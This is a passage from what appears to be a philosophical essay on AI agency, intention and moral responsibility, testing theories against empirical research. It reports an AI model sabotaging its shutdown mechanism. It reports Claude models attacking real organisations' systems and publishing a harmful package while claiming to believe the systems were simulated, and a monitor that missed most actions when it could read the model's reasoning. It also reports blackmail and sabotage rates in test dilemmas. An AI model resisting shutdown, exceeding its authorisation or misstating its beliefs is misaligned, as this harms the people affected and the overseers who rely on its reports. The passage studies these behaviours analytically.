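and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with a probability of only 0.1, and lets the mouse learn about the change. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was and the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four.

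The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, the mouse will go the wrong way. This doesn't count against its being an agent, because Kenton and colleagues' test compares what the mouse does after it has had time to adapt.

A thermostat fails this test on its own. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it.

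The same reasoning applies to many systems trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose a program learns to press a left-hand button because it opens a gate. If the engineers then stop the training and swap the wires so that the right-hand button opens the gate, the program will keep pressing the left-hand one. If they train it again, it will learn to press the right-hand one. On this definition the training process is an agent, but the finished program generally isn't, because it can no longer change.

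A language-model agent may pass where this program fails. Even after its developers stop training it, it can read an error message, work out that a command no longer does what it used to, and try a different one. Experiments are needed to find out how far it adapts, which may vary with the kind of task.

Kenton and colleagues' method can also distinguish an agent's ends from its means. The mouse cares where it slides only because where it ends up affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter cut that connection, for example by delivering the cheese at random, changes in the ice would stop affecting the mouse's choices. Similarly, if the fine were removed, the fine-sensitive sales agent would have no reason to adapt to changes in how dangerous a fault is, but the harm-sensitive agent still would.

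The method can reveal aims that a system's designers didn't intend. Some researchers had proposed designing content recommenders to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that they would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers often build such models from past users' clicks. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the predictions would change, and the recommendations would change with them. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that the recommender may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

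They also show that the number of agents in a system can depend on how much detail an observer includes when describing it. In one common design, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each will bring. In a detailed causal analysis, these are two agents with different objectives, while in a coarser one they form a single agent that pursues reward. Both descriptions are accurate. This complicates thick identity if the law needs one correct count, but Arbel and colleagues need only a count that helps the law place penalties where they will work.

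### Preferences and payoffs in language models

Arbel and colleagues support their view of AI agents by citing *Utility Engineering*, in which larger models made more coherent choices. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) list it with several other experiments in which language models behaved much like textbook expected-utility maximisers, including in choices involving risk and time.

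Hadfield and Koh warn economists not to assume that they can simply put AI agents into their existing economic models. Language models are trained on economics textbooks, so they may have learned how a rational agent is supposed to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell have also challenged the claim that language models' preferences are stable and steerable. The language models of the time were also poor at some of the reasoning that economic theory requires. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33 per cent better than guessing on a test of strategic economic reasoning. On another test, almost all the models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit.

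Those scores are weak evidence about today's models, which reason far better. But the doubts about stability remain, and the 2026 results from Wasson and colleagues and from *Incoherent Values?* support them.

But deterrence can work on an agent whose choices aren't perfectly coherent. Suppose a sales agent follows the noisy rule that researchers use to model human choices, with a β of 0.01, and the company can pay the fine of 1,000. When the chance of detection is 0.05, hiding a fault has an expected value of 50, and the agent hides it about 62 per cent of the time. When the chance rises to 0.2, the expected value falls to −100, and the agent hides the fault about 27 per cent of the time. The agent sometimes hides a fault and sometimes discloses it under the same conditions, so no strict ranking fits its choices, but more inspections would still protect many buyers.

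Coherent answers also do not show that a system can be deterred. A model might consistently rank a buyer's safety above a gain of 100 when a researcher asks, but still hide a fault from the buyer when it is trying to make a sale. Evidence about payoffs has to come from how a system acts while carrying out a task.

Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing programs have learned in simulated markets to keep prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that the programs try too few alternatives during learning, so they never learn that undercutting a rival would raise their profits. The programs respond to profits, but this explanation doesn't require them to intend to collude. A regulator who saw only the high prices might still suspect a conspiracy.

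Arbel and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let somebody shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again.

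Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend a self-interested concern to their copies. They may be right, but the researchers changed the wording as well as the stakes, and o3's response to "the machine" shows that wording alone can matter. A model might also be imitating how threatened computers behave in fiction.

Arbel and colleagues have built a website for readers who doubt that language models respond to legal incentives. Visitors can change the penalties and watch what the models do. This is a useful demonstration, but a controlled test would have to separate a response to the expected penalty from a response to the word "fine". An experimenter could compare a fine of 1,000 at a 0.05 chance of detection with the same fine at a 0.2 chance, and with a fine of 250 at a 0.2 chance, which has the same expected cost as the first condition. Another version could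 apply the fine only to a different company. If the agent became just as cautious, it would be reacting to the mention of penalties and not to its own payoffs.

### What a response to incentives can justify

If raising the expected penalty makes AI agents hide fewer faults, and enforcement costs less than the injuries it prevents, a legislature has a good reason to raise it. The legislature doesn't have to show that the agents understand why hiding a fault is wrong. A fine on an A-corp could also pay for an injured buyer's treatment when no human was at fault.

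This is a reason to penalise but not to blame. Deterrence can even be a reason to punish the innocent, as Wallace's objection to a theory like Schlick's suggests. If Betty will stop only when both twins suffer, there is a reason to punish Anna too, though she is innocent. Arbel and colleagues can accept such results for software because they make no claim about what an AI system deserves. Anyone who thinks an AI system might be a moral patient must ask whether it is fair to penalise one copy for what another did.

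The easiest agent to deter may also be a poor candidate for moral responsibility. A program that pursues one fixed goal and calculates every cost accurately would respond to fines as Becker's theory predicts, but Sripada argues that an agent with unalterable aims isn't responsible for what it does. The harm-sensitive agent may be a better candidate, but it discloses the fault with or without a fine, so a test that measured only responses to the fine would find none.

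A response to incentives can still be evidence of competence. To respond well, a sales agent has to work out the likely consequences of staying silent, notice when their probability changes and adjust its plans. It would need mostly the same abilities to protect a buyer for the buyer's own sake. An agent that recalculates as soon as the government doubles inspections can hardly be excused as unable to foresee the consequences of its actions. But changing the fine will not show whether the agent can also treat an injury as a reason to speak.

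## Assessing language-model agents, 2022 to 2026

Raising a fine tests one ability of a sales agent, foreseeing the penalty for staying silent. Moral agency requires other abilities too, and a machine could have some of them without the rest. Several philosophers and computer scientists therefore describe how far an AI system has each ability, without judging overall whether it is an agent.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, calls such a description an agency profile and gives it five dimensions:

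- Goal-directedness: the system keeps seeking certain states in many situations, despite disturbances. At a higher level it works out which actions would lead to which outcomes, and doesn't just repeat whatever has paid off before.
- Autonomy: it starts acting without a prompt and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy: it changes the world without needing a person to carry out its suggestions.
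- Planning: it takes steps now because they will help later, and it has learned which steps help.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

A plain chatbot scores low on autonomy and efficacy because it waits for a prompt and then only produces text. If a company connects the same model to email and a payment account and tells it to find customers, both scores go up. A profile therefore describes the whole set-up, not just the model.

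*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities of an agent. An agent can represent its situation, have goals, assign expected values to its possible actions, choose between them, carry out a plan, learn from surprises, and do all this more or less independently. This is close to the economic model of agency with learning added. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has a modest degree of agency by these criteria. Chai and Railton reserve self-reflection, an understanding of other minds and self-regulation by norms for more sophisticated agents, and these capacities make up most of what moral agency requires.

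Each of Jeff Sebo's three levels of agency, as Facal reports them, includes the ones below it, from minimal to intentional to rational. A profile allows more unusual combinations, such as a model that criticises its own reasons articulately but needs a person to start every task. Dung mentions people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes and so score low on efficacy but high on everything else. Nobody would think them lesser moral agents, so some dimensions must matter less to moral agency than others. Sebo's levels are more helpful here because he connects responsibility to the upper ones.

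### What a profile leaves undecided

The choice of dimensions is open to dispute. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook draws on philosophy, biology, psychology and other fields to propose eight. They include having a body and having parts that work together, neither of which is among Dung's five. Crook's main example is a video recommendation program that pursues watch time very effectively but can't reflect on that goal. Crook worries that people don't notice when such a program is working against them, because it lacks the body and self-starting movement by which they usually recognise agents.

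A profile also doesn't give an overall score for agency. Dung denies that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, since one may plan further ahead while the other acts more independently. That is reasonable, but a court deciding whether a program was a moral agent would need a threshold, which a profile doesn't provide.

The fine-sensitive and harm-sensitive sales agents could even have identical profiles. Both may pursue goals, start work unprompted, plan for weeks and reflect on their reasons. They differ in which reasons they act on, but the profile records only how well they can act for reasons in general. A regulator could still use the profile to decide how closely to supervise each agent, and an investigator could use it to decide which abilities to test next.

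### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, does give a verdict, which is that current language models can't be morally responsible. Most of them are transformers, a kind of neural network that calculates a probability for each possible next word-fragment. The program then picks one, usually with some randomness, which engineers call sampling. Keshet argues as follows:

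1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore they aren't morally responsible.

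Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's behaviour expresses a commitment. A swindler who lies for profit is committed to the lie in Keshet's sense, because the swindler stands behind it and can answer for it. This differs from commitment in Sen's sense, which involves choosing something one expects to leave one worse off.

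In the second premise, intentionality means being about something. When a person thinks that there is a dog in the yard, the thought is about the dog for that person, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet thinks commitment needs the intrinsic kind, because someone who makes a promise understands what they have taken on and can later recognise that they have broken it. In the third premise, free will means acting for reasons and owning one's actions, rather than being unpredictable.

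Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet argues that transformers learn statistical relations between words without access to what the words refer to, and that adding images has helped only a little. Sampling varies a model's answers without making them choices. Models that reason step by step only produce more text in the same way, then select an answer by its likelihood, consistency or an external score.

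Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, as Menace's beads showed. But engineers can switch sampling off and always take the most probable word fragment, and nobody thinks this settles whether a model is an agent. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the first stage, but not of the reinforcement learning that usually follows, in which developers sample answers from the model and reward the better ones. Models trained this way learn from more than the statistics of human writing.

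Functionalists reply more generally that a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it produces together with other states. If a state inside a network has that role, it is a belief, whatever the network is made of. Keshet answers that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a person needn't have states that mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about the organisation between input and output, and Keshet's description of how a transformer picks its next word-fragment doesn't show that this organisation is missing. A neuroscientist could similarly describe a human decision as neurons firing with certain probabilities, and it wouldn't follow that the person hadn't made a decision.

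Keshet agrees with compatibilists that free will doesn't require undetermined choices, but says that statistical correlations govern a transformer's behaviour and reasons don't. Compatibilists can object that a transformer may respond to reasons, and it could do so even if correlations govern its behaviour. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if the reasons were different, which investigators can test. Keshet has a better case on ownership, because a model that calls an action its own may do so only because its developers trained it to.

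Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, reach a similar conclusion from Anscombe's question "Why?". They think that giving reasons requires someone who can understand and challenge them, and that an AI system, because it isn't conscious, can only simulate this. That claim is open to the objections Semler raised against Véliz. They also worry that people who hand part of a task to a program may know less about what they are doing, and this worry doesn't depend on the claim about AI. For example, an artist who lets a program shade part of a drawing may be unable to say why the shading is as it is.

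### Testing for commitment and autonomy

Keshet complains that a model may insist that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. Investigators can check this by showing a model both answers and seeing whether it revises one of them, and whether its later conduct changes too.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes testing a system's commitment to a norm by whether it keeps doing as well as its resources allow when those resources change. The test relies on behaviour. Researchers have tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal states, but their methods can fail on changes as simple as adding "not" to a sentence, and Fleig-Goldstein doubts that better ones will arrive soon. Suppose engineers halve the amount of text a sales agent can take in at once. If the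 agent has only learned to read inspection reports from beginning to end, it may miss faults on the last page. An agent committed to warning buyers about faults would change its method, perhaps by looking for the most dangerous ones first.

This may detect skill better than commitment. The fine-sensitive agent could adapt just as cleverly by looking for the faults with the heaviest fines. A forgetful person can be wholly committed to a promise without finding a better way to remember it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that philosophers still have to work out which limitations excuse a failure.

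Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, apply the philosophical standard of personal autonomy to AI. By this standard, autonomous people act on values that are really theirs, have skills and attitudes such as critical reflection and self-respect, and have worthwhile options. Joseph Raz illustrated the need for options with a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later, and so isn't directing his life in any serious sense.

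Formosa and colleagues conclude that current AI systems lack full autonomy and even basic agency. They compare these systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, except that the systems can't critically revise what their developers have imposed. The comparison gives only limited support to a verdict about moral agency, since such people usually still have duties to others. Formosa and colleagues also describe language models as unable to adapt to new contexts, but today's agents routinely change their approach during a task. It is much less clear that they can revise their values. Formosa and colleagues don't rule out that a future system could be a limited kind of moral agent without being conscious.

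### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that investigators can apply to a program. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be at least as good for the agent, provided that the other action was certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

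Suppose a harm-sensitive sales agent would gain 100 by hiding a fault in a machine, but counts the risk of injury as a loss of 150. Silence is then worth −50 and disclosure 0, so the agent discloses the fault. If a mechanic were certain to make the machine safe either way, silence would be worth 100 and the agent would have no reason to disclose. Its intention in disclosing the fault is therefore to keep the buyer safe.

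Suppose the fine is 1,000 and the chance of an inspection is 0.2. For the fine-sensitive agent, silence is then worth 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −100. Silence is still worth −100 if the mechanic makes the machine safe but inspectors can fine the company for saying nothing, so the agent didn't intend to keep the buyer safe. But if the company were certain to escape the fine, silence would be worth 100, so the agent did intend to avoid the fine.

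An agent that cares about both safety and avoiding the fine is harder to classify. Silence is worth 100 − 200 − 150 = −250 to it. Silence would be worth −100 if only safety were guaranteed, −50 if only avoiding the fine were guaranteed, and 100 with both guarantees. Only both together make silence at least as good as disclosure. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action at least as good, and they count everything in that set as intended. The message also adds a line to a log file, but guaranteeing that line would make no difference, so it isn't in the set.

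Their final refinement deals with chance. If a buyer's own engineer was going to find the fault anyway, the agent's warning doesn't make that buyer safe, and the agent can't have intentionally caused the buyer's safety in that case. In full, the condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with the outcomes Y fixed as π would make them in circumstances W).

Here π is the agent's policy and π′ is another policy it could have followed. Y and W must be as small as possible, and the expected utilities depend on what the agent believes.

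Side effects don't count as intended, even when the agent foresees them. A sales agent that hides the fault to make a sale, knowing the buyer may be hurt, doesn't intend the injury. It may still deserve blame if it is a moral agent, since people are often to blame for harm they foresaw and accepted.

An agent intends its means as well as its ends. Suppose inspectors visit only after an accident. Making the machine safe would then also remove the risk of a fine, so even an agent that cares only about the fine would intend to keep the buyer safe, as a way to avoid the fine. To find out whether an agent values safety for its own sake, an investigator has to separate safety from the fine, for example by abolishing the fine while the danger remains.

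The definition also departs from Davidson's view. Under this definition, if an agent cares about both fines and injuries, its preferences and beliefs are enough to determine that it intends to avoid both. Davidson thought there was a further fact about which concern had caused the agent to speak.

### Trying the test on real systems

Investigators rarely know a program's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an investigator guarantees an outcome and watches whether the program changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the program always chooses the best action, whatever the investigator changes, and switches actions only when it gains by doing so.

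In one trial, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a sales agent that a mechanic will fix the machine could similarly draw attention to the danger. An investigator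 would need a comparison in which somebody mentions the danger without removing it.

The test can also mistake an accident for an intention. The sales agent described earlier crashes when it forecasts an injury, and the crash emails an error log to the buyer. If the investigator guarantees the buyer's safety, the agent doesn't forecast an injury, crash or send the email. Because its behaviour changes, the test wrongly implies that it sent the email to protect the buyer. Ward and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this program, because the program doesn't choose the best action in every situation. For example, it would still send the log in English to a buyer who reads only Spanish. The old problem of deviant causal chains therefore remains, and investigators need to vary more than one circumstance.

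### What five accounts would need

The philosophers of action disagree about what an investigator should look for, so each of their accounts calls for its own test.

| Account | What an investigator has to show | A test for the sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A particular desire and belief caused the warning in the right way | Remove one possible motive at a time, and check that the warning fits the buyer |
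| Fischer and Ravizza | The agent's own mechanism recognises moral reasons in an intelligible pattern and can act on them | Vary the danger while keeping the payoffs fixed, and record both statements and actions |
| Bratman | A prior plan guides the agent, which reconsiders it when there is good reason to | Let it decide on Monday, then give it other work and new facts before Friday |
| Korsgaard | It treats the danger as a reason, on a principle that covers similar cases | Ask for its principle, then try unfamiliar products and dangers |
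| Frankfurt | It wants concern for the buyer to be what moves it | Offer to remove the concern while guaranteeing that somebody else will warn every buyer |

Nobody has put a sales agent through all of these tests, but research from 2025 and 2026 bears on each row.

### What did Claude believe?

On Davidson's account, what an agent does intentionally depends on what the agent believes. A soldier who shoots a person he takes for a dummy in an exercise doesn't intentionally shoot a person. Investigators faced a similar question about Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had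 left them connected.

Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September 2026 it published a longer assessment, added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

In the most worrying case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that outside organisations installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. To check whether it could have recognised that the systems were real, investigators showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as a sign of the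 real internet in only about 1 per cent of its reasoning steps.

The investigators also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it settled on its harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. The figure later fell to near zero, stayed there while the model published the package, and then settled at around 30 per cent. In a separate comparison, describing the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read raised the rate from 13 to 27 per cent. When the model admitted some risk and the investigators asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

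Analyses of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it knew the truth and lied. In 44 of the 234 steps whose text called the surroundings simulated, one tool found signs that the model was representing them as real, but such tools can produce false results. Anthropic didn't find that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. A model might also interpret new evidence to fit what it has already written, without secretly believing otherwise. Under either explanation, the model's stated belief was poor evidence of why it acted. Anscombe's shopper, by contrast, can say what he is doing without observing himself, and his account doesn't depend on whether the detective is recording him.

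Trusting the model's stated belief also weakened monitoring. A monitoring program flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it had access to the whole record, including the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when investigators removed the reasoning.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish recognising reasons from acting on them, and the Anthropic investigators came close to testing the two separately. They edited the record to make the signs of a real system clearer, then let Mythos 5 continue from there. When they did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it noted that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of continuations, roughly as often as without the edit.

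A plain statement that the system was on the public internet worked much better. The model then never used its original route to publish the package, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative. This change in behaviour is probably enough to meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity, but it illustrates why Mele found that standard too weak. Someone who thinks a gun may well be loaded has a strong reason not to fire it, and shouldn't need to be certain to act on that reason.

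Another model in the assessment, an internal research model, stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company, apparently in response to a moral reason. When investigators replayed the run from that point, however, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time, and it never stopped when the company name was fictitious. The investigators then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning. When they wrote that the situation was real, the model stopped every time, and when they wrote that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. After a neutral opening, it stopped 14 per cent of the time.

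This model's stated reasoning could determine its behaviour, at least when someone else supplied the reasoning. With Mythos 5, clearer evidence changed the model's statements but left its actions much the same. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they count against any general rule that a model's written reasoning drives its behaviour, or that it has no effect on it.

A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This shows sensitivity to permission, which is morally relevant, but the model may treat permission only as a rule of the exercise. An experimenter could test between these explanations by keeping the permission in place and varying how badly the attack would hurt somebody.

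A weakness of all these experiments is that the edited records still contained the model's earlier harmful steps, which may have encouraged further harmful steps. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Plans or momentum?

The incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, so the models could pursue a goal through many steps. Bratman also requires a good planner to reconsider its plans when something important comes up.

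Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of trials. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. The investigators call this a momentum effect. It fits neither a Bratman-style commitment to stay within the limits, which would have survived three turns, nor a reasonable commitment to the original plan, which would have given way to the reminder whenever it came.

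The internal research model's persistence also depended on whether it had a way to quit. Its assigned target had shut down during the exercise, and it went looking elsewhere. When investigators replayed the exercise and gave it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that the target was down. It may have carried on in the original run partly because its instructions gave it no such option. An employer who wants a sales agent to refuse improper orders should therefore give it an easy way to refuse, whichever theory of its intentions is right.

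### Training on cases and training on reasons

For Korsgaard, an agent that treats danger as a reason in one case must treat it as a reason in relevantly similar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of training carries over to new cases. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22 per cent of the time on average.

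The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced a second set in which the assistant discussed its values and the ethics of the situation more openly. Training on the best version of this set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. The assistant resisted the temptations in both sets, so its actions alone can't explain the difference.

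In another set of examples, a user with a dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant, which faced no temptation itself, gave a careful answer. Training on this set worked as well as training on a set of temptation examples 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better in a wider assessment of its conduct. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), the rate rose to 19 per cent.

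These results fit the idea that the model learned something general, since advising a user is very different from deciding whether to blackmail an engineer. They don't show that the model acts for the reasons it learned to give. The researchers use "reasoning" to mean explanations written for the user, and the better answers may have taught the model to imitate a well-behaved character. Fictional stories also helped, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories had to show a psychologically healthy character, as many of theirs did, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI systems would have worked. The experiments measured what the Google DeepMind scientists call moral performance, and did so in new situations. This is better evidence of moral competence than performance in familiar situations, but the experimenters didn't vary one morally relevant fact at a time.

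Fleig-Goldstein cites the philosopher Raphaël Millière's criticism that ordinary training produces "shallow alignment", meaning surface habits that fail when norms such as honesty and harmlessness conflict. Training on the first set of examples seems to have had roughly this effect. Training on a much larger set of similar temptations reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, but that model did worse in the wider assessment than the one trained on advice.

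Research on consistency gives further grounds for caution. Wasson and colleagues found order effects, and Keshet cites a 2025 study in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decisions. Korsgaard's account also requires an agent to act on the principle it states. Anthropic reports that in an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 found a justification for fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. When investigators asked the internal research model whether it would go on if its target were certainly real, 225 of its 300 answers were no. In 210 of those 225 cases it then carried on with its task, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

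People do this too, and Korsgaard allows for defective actions. The useful comparison is between agents that can correct themselves and those that can't. When investigators pointed out its one-sided use of evidence, the internal research model conceded at least part of the criticism every time, and in 28 per cent of its answers it also changed its conclusion about whether the system was real. Mythos 5 did so less readily.

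### Whose values are they?

Frankfurt's account is the hardest to test, because a second-order volition is an attitude to one's own motives and training can easily produce statements of approval. A further complication is that the models Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about Claude's values gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

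The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that the model hasn't fully taken on the character its developers gave it. If so, "Claude approves of being honest" may be true of the character without being true of the model, just as an actor can play an honest person well without caring about honesty. But the gap could also arise because the two questions resemble different texts in the training data, in which case it would reveal little about approval of any kind.

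An investigator could offer a sales agent an update that removes its concern for buyers, and guarantee that a human colleague will warn every buyer after the update. Refusing would then prevent no injuries, so if a harm-sensitive agent still refused, it might be because it wants to be an agent that cares. The investigator should repeat the offer with a different name and wording, and check that the agent doesn't refuse every update. Even a consistent refusal would not answer Watson's objection, since training could have produced the refusal too.
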